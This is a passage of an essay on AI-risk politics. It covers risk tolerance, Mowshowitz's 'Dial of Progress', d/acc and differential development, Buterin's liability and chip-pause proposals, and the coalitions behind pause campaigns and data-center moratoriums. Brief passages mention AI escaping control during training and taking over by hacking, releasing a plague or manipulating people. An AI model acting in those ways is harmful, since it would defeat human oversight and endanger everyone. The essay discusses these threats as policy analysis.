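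Values matter most when the risk is neither tiny nor overwhelming. Aaronson's 2 per cent is below every limit in the tenfold illustration, so he could reasonably go ahead if he cared mainly about people alive today. It is above the 1.3 per cent limit for someone who counts ten generations and expects AI only to make the first of them richer. Alexander's 20 per cent is too high at a curvature of 2 but acceptable with logarithmic utility, or if AI would double lifespans and nothing else could. Verdon thinks the risk is close to zero, while Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain, so he would disagree with them about building superintelligence now even if all three had the same values.

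Someone can therefore value growth as much as any accelerationist and still want to stop superintelligence, if they think it is likely enough to kill everyone. Even if they would otherwise accept the risk, they might want to delay superintelligence because they expect it to be much safer in ten years and don't expect the world to become much more dangerous in the meantime.

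## Progress studies and d/acc: can support for technology be selective?

Someone who wants faster growth but fears superintelligence has to persuade a government to treat AI differently from other technologies. If warnings about AI make voters and legislators more suspicious of technology in general, AI risk advocates could hold back the reactors, apartments and medicines they support.

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), sees the warnings as part of a wider hostility to technology. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), he blames this hostility on bad ideas, not bad people. His list of those ideas, which 404 Media quotes, starts with "existential risk" and includes sustainability, tech ethics, risk management and de-growth. He also writes that if someone prevents an AI from existing, the deaths it could have prevented are a form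 of murder. Fortune (2023) read the essay as partly a tirade against risk management.

The people on Andreessen's list want different things. Supporters of degrowth want rich economies to stop expanding, while Yudkowsky and Soares want more nuclear plants and faster drug approval. Andreessen may think they share an ideology, or he may think their differences don't matter because everyone on the list slows technology down in practice.

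### A single dial

In June 2023, four months before the manifesto, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested why an intelligent person might ignore such differences. Andreessen and Tyler Cowen, the economist who helped name progress studies, had just dismissed warnings about AI with arguments Mowshowitz found bizarrely poor. He considers them excellent thinkers, so he looked for a political explanation, which he called the Dial of Progress.

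In this model, a single dial sets a society's policies on housing, energy, medicine and AI, so the society can't choose them separately. Many small decisions turn the dial up or down. Turning it up lets people build and invent without asking permission, but also brings accidents, lost jobs and perhaps disasters. Turning it down prevents some of those accidents and protects existing jobs and companies, but people build and discover much less.

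Someone who believes this, and thinks stagnation would ruin civilization, should support progress in every field. They might agree that a narrow exception for extinction risks would be ideal, but they would expect any public campaign for one to reduce support for technology in general. They would also expect the resulting AI rules to protect established companies and obstruct everyday uses without preventing a catastrophe.

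Mowshowitz is guessing at other people's motives here. Cowen himself has said something similar, though about Covid. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed letting small groups choose to infect themselves in a controlled way and then isolate. Cowen replied that in practice this would amount to letting the virus spread, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent".

*America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (a16z, 2024) gives the transcript of a March 2024 discussion of technology policy between Cowen and Andreessen. When Cowen asked how to speed up deployment, Andreessen asked whether he meant AI specifically. Cowen said he meant everything, including energy and biomedicine, because "it's all increasingly interrelated", and Andreessen agreed. Andreessen then argued that AI needs chips, chips need factories, and regulations make factories hard to build. This argument about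 supply chains is different from the claim that voters can't tell one technology from another.

Restricting one technology could still affect others through supply chains. Andreessen hopes that data centers will create demand for new nuclear, geothermal and fusion plants. If governments halted frontier AI, some of those plants might lose their main customer.

Andreessen also accepts some safety rules. He told Cowen that governments should regulate uses instead of the technology, so a drug designed by AI would need the same approval as any other drug. He thinks someone has to build a defense against each threat from AI, such as AI that protects computers from AI-driven hacking. Regulating uses works poorly against a system that escapes control during training or testing, before anyone has put it to a regulated use.

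### What Covid shows about the dial

Mowshowitz uses Covid to illustrate both the dial and its limits. Ideally, officials would have compared the costs and health effects of each activity and changed the rules as they learned more. Instead, he says, one side always wanted more precautions and the other always wanted a return to normal. But the rules gradually became more sensible about masks, surfaces, outdoor gatherings and risky activities such as singing. He credits people willing to support a sensible version of a policy while opposing a foolish one.

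One reader of his essay thought leaders were partly responsible for the dial. Early in the pandemic, officials could have explained that masks were scarce and hospitals needed them most. Instead, many told the public that masks didn't work, then reversed themselves. On this view, people can handle more than one dial, but leaders who assume they can't will send cruder messages, which lead to cruder policies.

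Mowshowitz also says that if he controlled a single dial for technological progress, he would turn it up about as far as it goes, even though he considers extinction from AI a very real risk. He thinks people in a prosperous society would have more time to think and more to protect, so they would make better decisions about AI. They might also feel less need to gamble on AI if housing, energy and science were no longer stagnating.

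This resembles Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies buy more safety, and it has a similar weakness. Cheap housing would take many years to change how people think about risk, and superintelligence might arrive first. Mowshowitz accepts that in some cases his choice would get everyone killed. But if the dial theory were completely true, he and Andreessen would make much the same choice, so much of their practical disagreement is about whether governments can make an exception for frontier AI.

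### Do restrictions spread?

Governments often tighten rules on one technology while loosening them on another. In May 2025, the White House ordered a reform of nuclear regulation and moved to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research. That September, California's legislature voted for denser housing and, a day later, for new duties on AI developers.

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Michael Nielsen (2023), a scientist who has written widely about the dangers of technology, thinks humans are quite good at abandoning dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones. His older examples include asbestos, the insecticide DDT and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. People have given up or restricted each of these without ending the chemical industry.

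But restrictions do spread within a field. American regulators never approved thalidomide, yet the harm it did abroad helped persuade Congress to pass a law in 1962 requiring manufacturers to prove that every new drug is effective as well as safe. Many people would defend that rule, but it also contributed to the slow approvals that Yudkowsky and Soares complain about. The accident at Three Mile Island likewise led to new requirements for reactors across the country.

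DDT is better evidence for the dial than Nielsen's use of it suggests. Rachel Carson's attack on pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962) helped to create the modern environmental movement. In 1970 that movement won laws such as the California Environmental Quality Act, which opponents of apartment buildings still use in court. Smog and oil spills also contributed to those laws, but a campaign against one group of chemicals helped to build a movement with much broader aims.

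These examples are selective and can't show how often limits spread this way. But they suggest that limits on frontier AI are more likely to affect other AI, such as medical software, than housing or energy. The risk to other technologies would be greater if the limits came from a broad movement against technology, which is one reason for advocates to choose their allies carefully.

### Mowshowitz's trades

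Mowshowitz offers several trades to people who believe in the dial. AI risk advocates could put less effort into building a mass movement and more into persuading companies and officials, who can consider a detailed proposal. Believers could then support that work privately. Advocates could also ask for more safety research instead of slower development. Mowshowitz cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that developers spend as much on making sure AI doesn't kill everyone as on making it more capable.

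He also proposes that advocates campaign harder for housing, energy, immigration, medicine and everyday uses of AI, and that Cowen and Andreessen shift their efforts toward the same subjects. If the two men were tired of arguing about extinction, they could decline to discuss it in public.

Nobody can make such a bargain for a whole movement, and by October Andreessen was listing existential risk among the ideas he opposed. One reader warned that a mass movement against AI might form anyway, and that it might demand much cruder policies if the people who best understood the danger stayed away.

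The proposal to campaign for other technologies also makes it harder to tell whether support for them is sincere, since an advocate might praise nuclear power to get accelerationists to listen. Mowshowitz says his support is sincere, and his record makes this believable. He announced Balsa Research, a small policy nonprofit, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. It has concentrated on repealing the Jones Act, a 1920 law that requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be American-built and mostly owned and crewed by Americans. He also wanted it to work on housing and environmental review. The Jones Act campaign in particular is unlikely to be a tactic for winning arguments about superintelligence.

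### Crawford's solutionism

Jason Crawford, the progress writer who explained the danger of mirror bacteria, thinks people who support technology should take responsibility for making it safe. He calls this solutionism, which means acknowledging a technology's risks, helping to identify them and working out how to solve them. He opposes both people who deny the risks and people who treat them as a reason to give up.

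In 2023, Crawford applied this to AI in replies to readers of Roots of Progress. He rejected a "false dichotomy between safetyism and anti-safetyism" and gave nuclear power as an example. He praised engineers for designing containment structures, which he credited with helping to prevent casualties at Three Mile Island. But he thought regulators did harm by adopting a review and approval system that gave them no incentive to weigh costs against benefits. For AI, he wanted effective safety engineering without a similar regulator. He also opposed centralizing control of AI, overregulating it, and stopping or pausing its development.

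Some readers thought Crawford had conceded too much. One said that solutionism sounded like central planning, and another said that nobody can identify the real dangers of a technology in advance. Crawford answered that he didn't expect a central authority to make AI safe. A different critic complained that attention to hypothetical dangers distracts from present harms, such as companies using artists' work without permission.

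Crawford's solutionism is harder to apply when engineers don't yet have a solution. They can learn from a nuclear meltdown and try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second attempt with superintelligence. Crawford accepted that reasoning for biology in his later essay on mirror bacteria, where he wants scientists to hold back until they can contain or correct a mistake. Solutionism is therefore compatible with stopping a technology, so Crawford needs a reason to treat AI differently.

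### Bostrom's idea: change the order

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002, but people had tried to put protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones long before that. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* mentions the Mohists of ancient China, who taught threatened states to defend themselves in order to make aggressive war impractical.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes and examines Bostrom's original argument. Bostrom thought governments probably couldn't permanently stop everyone from developing a profitable technology. An imperfectly enforced ban might be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm, but not for tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, since one violation could be fatal. But people can still influence how quickly technologies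 arrive and in what order.

Vaccines, protective gear and disease sensors should therefore be developed before new biological weapons. According to *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, Bostrom considers and rejects the objection that a feasible technology will appear whatever anyone does. Even if every feasible technology eventually appears, the order matters, because people are safer if they already have a defense when the weapon arrives. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, since an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock on a house is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

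Bostrom's list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence. He knew it was dangerous, but he thought humanity would have to face that danger eventually and that an early superintelligence could reduce other risks, for instance by helping to develop defenses against nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly a few years earlier, when he decided to pursue AI as fast as possible. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, though he thinks it may prove essential for defense. People who agree that defenses should come first can therefore still disagree about whether to speed up a particular technology.

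### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, turned Bostrom's idea into a broader program called d/acc in a November 2023 essay. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin was writing a month after Andreessen's manifesto and agreed with much of the case for technology. He thinks the FDA is far too slow to approve drugs, and that delaying progress by even a decade does enormous harm. He also warns that slowing one sector is risky because sectors depend on each other.

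Buterin, who disagrees with Andreessen about AI, considers it a new kind of mind and not just another tool. He too makes a targeted exception for it, because he thinks a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, while he expects that parts of civilization would survive a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic and could rebuild.

Buterin also doubts that markets will produce the right technologies on their own. He argues that London's air became cleaner and the ozone layer began to recover because people deliberately worked on those problems. One reader objected that these examples are poor guides to superintelligence, since people had years to react to smog and might have no time to react to a hostile AI. Buterin's answer is to build defenses beforehand.

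In *d/acc*, his January update, Buterin (2025) explains the program by dropping one part at a time. People who want decentralized acceleration without emphasizing defense have no answer to weapons that make attacking easier. People who want defense without decentralization may end up with constant surveillance, and the authorities may themselves cause the danger. He notes that government-funded gain-of-function research may have started the Covid pandemic. People who want decentralized defense without acceleration give up the benefits of progress and leave an opening for anyone who secretly cheats. He thinks slowing down has sometimes worked, as with the spread of nuclear weapons, but can't work forever.

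He wants faster progress in four kinds of defense:

- Physical defense includes infrastructure that still works when supply chains or communications fail.
- Biological defense includes clean indoor air, rapid tests, early warning from sewage, and vaccines that many laboratories can make.
- Cyber defense protects computers, money and private information from attackers.
- Information defense helps people recognize scams and falsehoods without a central censor.

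Buterin illustrates biological defense with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers can detect the new virus within a day or so of scientists sequencing it. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when a tester detects the virus and stay home when they test positive, and the outbreak disappears in two months.

Partial measures could achieve this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air cuts that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people take precautions that prevent two-thirds of the infections they would otherwise cause, the average falls by a further 40 per cent, to 0.9. Each round of infection is then smaller than the last, so the outbreak dies out without a government-ordered lockdown.

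Buterin's preference for building defenses over banning weapons also comes from his experience with online communities. He helped design a system that divided a pool of money among projects according to how many people supported them. When he let participants pay to reduce a project's share, many hated it. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it much harder to agree on what to punish than on what to support. This is a reasonable explanation for d/acc's emphasis, but it also means the program is weakest at imposing limits, which are what AI risk advocates most want for frontier AI.

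### If AI has to slow down

Some people concerned about AI safety criticized the 2023 essay on the grounds that, if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may not be time to build the defenses. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism he received. He conceded that he had offered no specific strategy for slowing down dangerous AI, and his update proposes two.

The milder one is legal liability, which would let people sue over damage that AI causes. Buterin would start with users, because they decide what an AI does. Holding them liable should encourage companies to build tools that stay under a person's control. Some users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold AI developers and the companies that run their models liable. He suggests extending liability to anyone whose equipment an AI hijacks to cause a disaster, which would give hospitals, laboratories and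 power companies a strong reason to improve their security.

Liability adapts to new technology better than a fixed threshold does. Buterin thought Wiener's SB 1047 depended too much on the cost of training, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a very good model for a reported $6 million. SB 53's threshold for computing power has a similar weakness. But liability does much less to deter companies from causing the worst disasters. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion in court, even if it does far more damage, and nobody could sue it after human extinction.

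If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a secure component in industrial AI chips. The chips would keep running only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. He would exempt consumer devices, and he accepts that some computing power would escape the scheme.

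The signatures would not identify particular machines, so the three bodies could authorize either all the chips or none. Buterin chose this design because he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligence, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. But it would make the pause much less selective, because a laboratory using the chips to design vaccines would lose them along with a company training a dangerous model. Since the chips need all three signatures, any one body could also shut them down by refusing to sign, which is a lot of power for a program meant to avoid central control.

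Buterin calls both proposals temporary. He estimates that a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier, so restrictions on large machines eventually stop working. He would use the time to improve defenses against the ways an AI might take over, such as hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people. Yudkowsky and Soares would use a much longer halt to make some people more intelligent. Buterin's defenses, which include cleaner air and more secure computers, would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, but his plan assumes that people can defend themselves well against something much more intelligent than they are.

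### Is a missile shield defensive?

D/acc requires people to tell defense from attack, which Nielsen argues is often difficult. One of his examples is President Reagan's "Star Wars" program of the 1980s, which was supposed to protect the United States from Soviet missiles, but which many analysts feared would make nuclear war more likely.

Suppose two rival countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. If its rival launches all its missiles, 900 get through, so the shield hardly helps. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles, the shield can stop the 100 that remain, which makes it safe for that country to start a war. The rival can see this too, and may attack before the shield is ready.

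Giving both countries a shield doesn't solve the problem, because the shield would protect whichever country struck first from retaliation. Each would therefore have more reason to hurry.

If two rival countries both filter the air in their buildings, an airborne pathogen becomes less useful to either as a weapon. One country could still gain an advantage by filtering its own air and then releasing a pathogen on a rival that hadn't, so it matters that everyone can get filters. Nielsen makes a similar point about vaccines, which a government could withhold from its enemies. Balvi, a fund that Buterin supports, requires the projects it pays for to publish their designs, which makes it harder for anyone to monopolize them.

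People can therefore distinguish defense from attack in some cases by asking what would happen if everyone, including an aggressor, had the technology. The answer is less clear for brain-computer interfaces, which Buterin hopes will help people keep up with AI. Nielsen points out that governments or companies could use these devices to influence their wearers. He recommends that independent evaluators regularly reconsider which technologies are protective, because the answer can change. This is sensible advice for a funder, but it is hard to write into law.

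### Who would pay for defense?

Even when people agree that a technology is defensive, companies may not build enough of it. Nielsen asks how d/acc would change the market, since much of the benefit of safety goes to people who don't pay for it. He notes that Covid vaccine makers captured very little of the vaccines' value to society, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if their profits had been ten times as large. Bigger rewards would encourage other companies to prepare for the next pandemic.

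Some investors think defensive technology can be profitable anyway. The startup investor Entrepreneur First ran a program called def/acc, which 80,000 Hours promoted alongside its interview with Buterin. Buterin's own funding proposal from 2025 relies more on donations. In a system he calls deep funding, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models then estimate the answers to thousands of similar questions, and the models whose estimates best match the jurors' answers determine how to divide the money. This might distribute donations more fairly, but it leaves open where enough money would come from.

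D/acc has attracted people from progress studies as well as from cryptocurrency. In November 2024, Buterin discussed it with Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado, an economist who writes about progress, in Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024). Participants in these discussions can hold very different views. According to Mowshowitz, Hanson would push technological progress as far as possible even if machines eventually replaced biological humans, because he regards such machines as our descendants.

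Nielsen describes effective altruism, e/acc, d/acc and progress studies as forms of "technocratic capitalism", because they all expect more technology to solve the problems technology causes. Relying on technology in this way gives more power to the people who build it. Publishing the code does little to change this, since only a tiny fraction of people have the skill and time to modify it. His criticism differs from Torres's, because someone could share this faith in technology without wanting a posthuman future.

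### Dangers with no defense

Nielsen's most serious objection, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), is that there may be no defense against some technologies. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but before physicists understood nuclear reactions, it would have seemed absurd that bringing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city.

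Whether a discovery is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what people have already built. A new pathogen might be harmless in a world with good vaccines and clean air, and d/acc would help in that case. But if nothing could protect people from a discovery, they would be safe only if no one made it. D/acc doesn't include a plan for preventing such discoveries, and Nielsen thinks superintelligence would probably bring them sooner. Making the AI obedient wouldn't solve the problem, because it might obey a terrorist.

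This possibility makes it harder to promise that AI will remain the only exception. Under the rule about unrecoverable loss, opponents of a technology are expected to explain how it could kill everyone, but Nielsen points out that publishing a detailed explanation might help someone do it. And if many branches of science could lead to recipes for ruin, governments might have to restrict all of them under the same rule. An advocate's support for technology in general therefore depends on such recipes being rare.

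## Pause campaigns and data-center opposition: who does not fit the pattern

Yudkowsky, Alexander, Mowshowitz and Buterin all want limits on frontier AI and more of most other technologies, but a few prominent examples don't show how common that combination is. One effective altruist called it "fairly idiosyncratic" because it doesn't follow the usual political divisions. Many people who now campaign against AI companies don't share it. By 2026 they included environmental groups that also oppose nuclear power, conservatives who consider superintelligence blasphemous, and residents who didn't want a data center near their homes.

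### What surveys show

No published survey seems to have asked the same people about superintelligence, nuclear power, housing and economic growth. Surveys of effective altruists, AI safety researchers and rationalist readers each cover a small part of the question.

In 2024, about 250 effective altruists and 125 AI alignment researchers answered a pair of surveys. More than 60 per cent of the researchers agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". On moral values, both groups scored low on traditionalism, so attachment to old ways of life probably doesn't explain why so many of the researchers support a pause or slowdown. The organizers' report doesn't cover views on nuclear power, housing or growth.

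The effective altruists rated AI risk as a less promising cause than they expected each other to. They predicted an average rating of 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. The organizers recruited people through the two communities' online forums, and one reader suspected that most respondents were junior. The organizers replied that about 80 per cent of the researchers had funding for their work and that 18 per cent led or helped to lead an organization.

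A larger survey of effective altruists asked which causes deserve money, not which technologies they support. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that the priority they gave to nuclear security fell to its lowest recorded level in 2024. That cause concerns weapons, so the result does not show what they think of nuclear power plants.

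The annual census of the rationalist forum LessWrong comes closer to measuring attitudes to technology. In the 2023 edition, 400 people gave an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 to the statement that genetically modified organisms will make farming more effective. The statement that claims about the end of the world are always exaggerated averaged only 2.6. These readers evidently like at least one controversial technology and take some predictions of catastrophe seriously. But the published averages don't show whether the people most worried about AI were also the most enthusiastic about modified crops.

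The 2024 census also gives some idea of how many rationalists act on transhumanist hopes. Of the 262 people who answered a question about cryonics, 5 per cent had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. Another 25 per cent said they would like to sign up, and 30 per cent didn't want to. Only 279 people took the census, and they chose to take part, so the figures may not represent the forum's readers.

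Alexander's readers would be a better group to ask. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents, about 5,500 of whom let Alexander publish their answers. With a sample that large, a few more questions would show how often people who support nuclear power and new housing also want limits on developing superintelligence.

Polls of the general public offer some indirect evidence. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 59 per cent of American adults favored building more nuclear power plants. That June, half of adults told Pew that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* cites the June result.

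If both figures are right, at least 9 per cent of adults were worried about AI and also favored more reactors, because 50 per cent were worried and only 41 per cent didn't favor more reactors. The overlap could be as high as 50 per cent, and would be about 30 per cent if the two opinions were unrelated. Nine per cent of American adults is more than 20 million people, far more than effective altruism could have persuaded. This supports the targeted exception a little, but unease about AI in daily life is very different from a fear of extinction.

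AI risk advocates have many potential allies among people who dislike AI, but most of those people have main concerns other than existential risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters had a more negative opinion, on balance, of AI than of the immigration enforcement agency ICE. It also cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI.

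### The technology bucket error

Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, thinks people on both sides are wrong to argue about technology in general. In July 2023 she called this a bucket error, the rationalist writer Anna Salamon's term for treating several separate ideas as one. In Salamon's example, a girl tearfully denies misspelling a word when told of the mistake, because she thinks being a writer and spelling well are the same thing.

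Elmore argues that "technology" is far too broad a category to predict how AI will turn out. It includes plows, butterfly hair clips, life-saving glucose monitors and computer viruses. It also includes nuclear and chemical weapons, which enthusiasts tend to leave out when they list the technologies that skeptics wrongly feared. She points out that restrictions on those weapons haven't held the world back. AI is a technology, but she thinks people could just as accurately call it a weapon or, once it is generally intelligent, an "alien mind", and people would forecast different outcomes depending on the label. She would rather ask what something more intelligent than humans could do to people, and how to prevent it.

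Elmore, one of the best-known campaigners for a pause, fits the pattern. She thinks that technological progress so far has improved people's lives enough to outweigh its downsides, and that critics take older inventions for granted. But she puts less weight on a general presumption in favor of technology than Yudkowsky or Alexander does.

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, agreed with much of her essay but defended the presumption in favor of technology. He compared it to the rule that lying is bad. The rule has exceptions, but someone who follows it will demand strong evidence before telling a lie, and will usually be right. He also thinks that many people, perhaps most, are biased against new technologies while happily using the ones that were new a decade ago. If he is right, the presumption helps correct that bias.

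Barnett said he strongly supported safety research and careful regulation, but he hadn't seen a good argument that ordinary business incentives would probably lead to catastrophe. Unless catastrophe was probable, he saw no reason to treat AI as an exception to the rule that technology is good.

Another reader answered that someone could give AI a 90 per cent chance of bringing wonderful results and still find the other 10 per cent unacceptable, because people can reverse most technologies but might not be able to reverse this one. That seems right, and Barnett agreed that the risk was too high. He was asking whether AI would probably be good. Supporters of a targeted exception can agree with him about the most likely outcome and still think governments should restrict AI.

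A third reader defended judging AI by the record of technology as a whole. Nobody has built a general AI to examine, so the reader thought the only sound method was to use the largest possible set of past examples, and technology has clearly done more good than harm. But a technology can be good on average and still cause a rare disaster, as hydropower did when the Banqiao Dam failed. The same reader compared building AI to a bone marrow transplant that kills two-thirds of patients who would all die without it. That comparison assumes humanity will die if it doesn't build AI soon, which is a much stronger claim than that technology is usually good.

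If Elmore is right, advocates don't need to explain why they support reactors and oppose superintelligence, since nobody should expect one opinion to follow from the other. But a presumption is useful when evidence is thin, because it determines who has to make the case. Under Barnett's rule, people who want a restriction have to show that the danger is real.

### The case against allying with neo-Luddites

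In December 2022, artists filled the portfolio website ArtStation with protests against AI-generated images, and some wanted to hire a lobbyist to campaign for stricter copyright law. A few of Barnett's friends suggested that people worried about extinction should help them, since anything that hindered AI would give researchers more time. Barnett argued against this in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*. He used "neo-Luddites" for people who want to restrict AI mainly to protect workers' incomes. He thought cheap, personalized entertainment was too valuable to give up to protect those incomes.

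He objected to campaigning for the artists' own policies, though not to saying, "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason". AI development depends on computing power, data and better algorithms, and a law that restricts one of these leaves companies free to improve the others. If the law is later relaxed, companies may use what they have learned in the meantime to advance very suddenly. A law designed for another purpose will slow the dangerous parts of AI only by coincidence.

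Barnett argued that bad regulation could even make AI more dangerous. He imagined a copyright law that allowed companies to train models only on out-of-copyright material, so that talking to an AI might feel like talking to someone from over 95 years ago. Such a law might also deny researchers data that would help with alignment. He worried that bad regulation would be hard to replace, and he expected better opportunities later, because "human extinction is actually quite a natural thing to care about".

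Several readers thought he had misrepresented the artists. One said the artists were asking for payment, or for the right to decide whether companies could use their work, a right record companies already had over music. Another doubted that data useful for alignment was public; if it wasn't, stricter copyright wouldn't take it away. A third accepted that restrictions would make some safety research harder, but said that what matters is whether they hinder dangerous research more. Restrictions that cost companies revenue might well do that.

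One reader used a more detailed model to show how the level of a limit could matter. In an example with invented numbers, today's methods could eventually produce a dangerous AI by brute force, using 100 units of computing power. With better methods, developers would need only 20 units if they ignored safety and 40 if they built the AI safely. A limit of 50 would prevent the brute-force approach and still allow the safe design. A limit of 30 would be much worse, because it would prohibit the safe design but allow the careless one. A limit of 10 would prevent all three, but a government that later raised it gradually would have to pass through the range between 20 and 40. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the reader came to no firm conclusion.

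Barnett conceded that if very powerful AI was less than five years away, helping vaguely friendly groups pass badly designed laws would be "desperate, but sensible". Those five years end in December 2027, and many AI risk advocates now expect superintelligence within a few years, so by his own standard they have some reason to accept imperfect allies. But he was right that better opportunities would come. SB 53 deals explicitly with loss of control, and the Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence outright.

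### A coalition with many motives

The wider coalition's first big victory was over a 2025 attempt by Republicans in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and populists such as Steve Bannon fought the plan for very different reasons, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

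Some of the conservatives like technology. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to protect a state law on AI and children, and also to keep the state's regulation light so that innovation could continue. A group of Christian ministers told the White House that they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly", not slowed down.

Others have deeper objections. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast and wrote a book attacking transhumanism, told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind is among the most blasphemous things a person could do. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, traces this feeling to the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Yudkowsky hopes humanity's descendants will become whatever they wish to be, so he and Allen could both support a ban on superintelligence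 but disagree about what should happen afterwards. Allen's opposition doesn't come from the ideology that Torres describes.

The coalition also includes people who think the focus on extinction risk is a distraction. The investor Roger McNamee, a critic of large technology companies, says a system that applies statistics to stored data can't become an existential threat. He thinks companies began talking about extinction to make their products seem revolutionary.

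Campaigns that focus on extinction are much smaller. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched in San Francisco with Stop the AI Race, and Elmore and Soares spoke. The protesters wanted the heads of AI companies to promise to pause if all their competitors did too, which is a modest, targeted demand. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political group trying to build a broader movement, told Transformer that conversations about extinction among rich San Francisco technologists won't bring hundreds of people to a protest. He expects concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers to do that.

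### Stopping data centers

In December 2025, more than 200 organizations asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers because of their effects on electricity bills and the climate. Sanders was the first member of Congress to support them. In his February 2026 statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he recalled that people had considered the idea "radical, fringe and Luddite" only a few months earlier. The mayor of Denver had just announced a moratorium in his city.

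Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national data-center moratorium in March. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders' office describes it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity", so the bill combined the environmental campaign with the language of AI risk advocates. Yudkowsky and Soares met Sanders in February, but he already supported a moratorium by then.

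Labor groups supported the bill for their own reasons. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) endorsed it, as a national nurses' union already had. The AAUP complained that university administrators were signing multimillion-dollar contracts with AI companies, even though technology executives admitted they hadn't defined any educational uses for their products.

By June the number of organizations had grown to more than 520, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). They included Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, but also Americans for Financial Reform. Local campaigns have achieved more than the national one. A campaigner quoted by Kolhatkar, in *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together*, says that several hundred places have passed moratoriums of some kind, including Minneapolis,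 Spokane and Sarasota County in Florida. The measures vary a great deal. In Monterey Park, California, voters approved a permanent ban.

Stopping data-center construction would be a clumsy way to prevent superintelligence. Companies could still train very large models in the data centers they already have. Some already operate clusters of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about a month at a realistic 40 per cent of full speed. A moratorium would make it harder to build much larger clusters, which might slow progress considerably, but it would also delay harmless computing.

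Developers can also move their projects. The AI Now Institute notes in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* that when residents near Memphis opposed a data center, the developer took it across the state line. A new data center can also raise electricity bills for everyone in a utility's service area, including people who had no vote on it. The institute, which also opposes a rapid nuclear build-out for AI, therefore wants a national moratorium until the government has public protections in place. Its argument is sound for electricity bills, which depend on where developers build, but weaker for extinction. An AI trained abroad could be just as dangerous to Americans, so MIRI wants an international agreement.

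Some people who distrust AI companies also doubt that moratoriums are the solution. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, calls them a tempting shortcut and argues that the harder task is to give the public control over how AI develops. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a moratorium can work only if officials use the time to collect data, make companies more transparent, and bring legislators, industry and residents together. A pause in AI development can also work only if officials use the time in these ways.

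### What AI safety groups say about the alliance

Two organizations that campaign on AI risk want to work with opponents of data centers, though their representatives do not go as far as endorsing a moratorium. McCoy of Humans First thinks the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and political influence on its own. He expects Congress to pass some kind of AI law, and he told Transformer that the groups that organize voters will decide what it contains. He describes data centers and job losses as symptoms, and says the disease is "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives". That diagnosis is much closer to Sanders's politics than to Yudkowsky's, since an accountable company could also build an AI that killed everyone.

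John Sherman runs GuardRail Now, a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public. He spent decades in television and video production and became worried about AI after reading an article by Yudkowsky in 2023. He says extinction is his main concern, but that advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination". He wants them to reach out eagerly to people who worry about data centers or about their children, because he thinks the movement has made little progress by talking to its own members.

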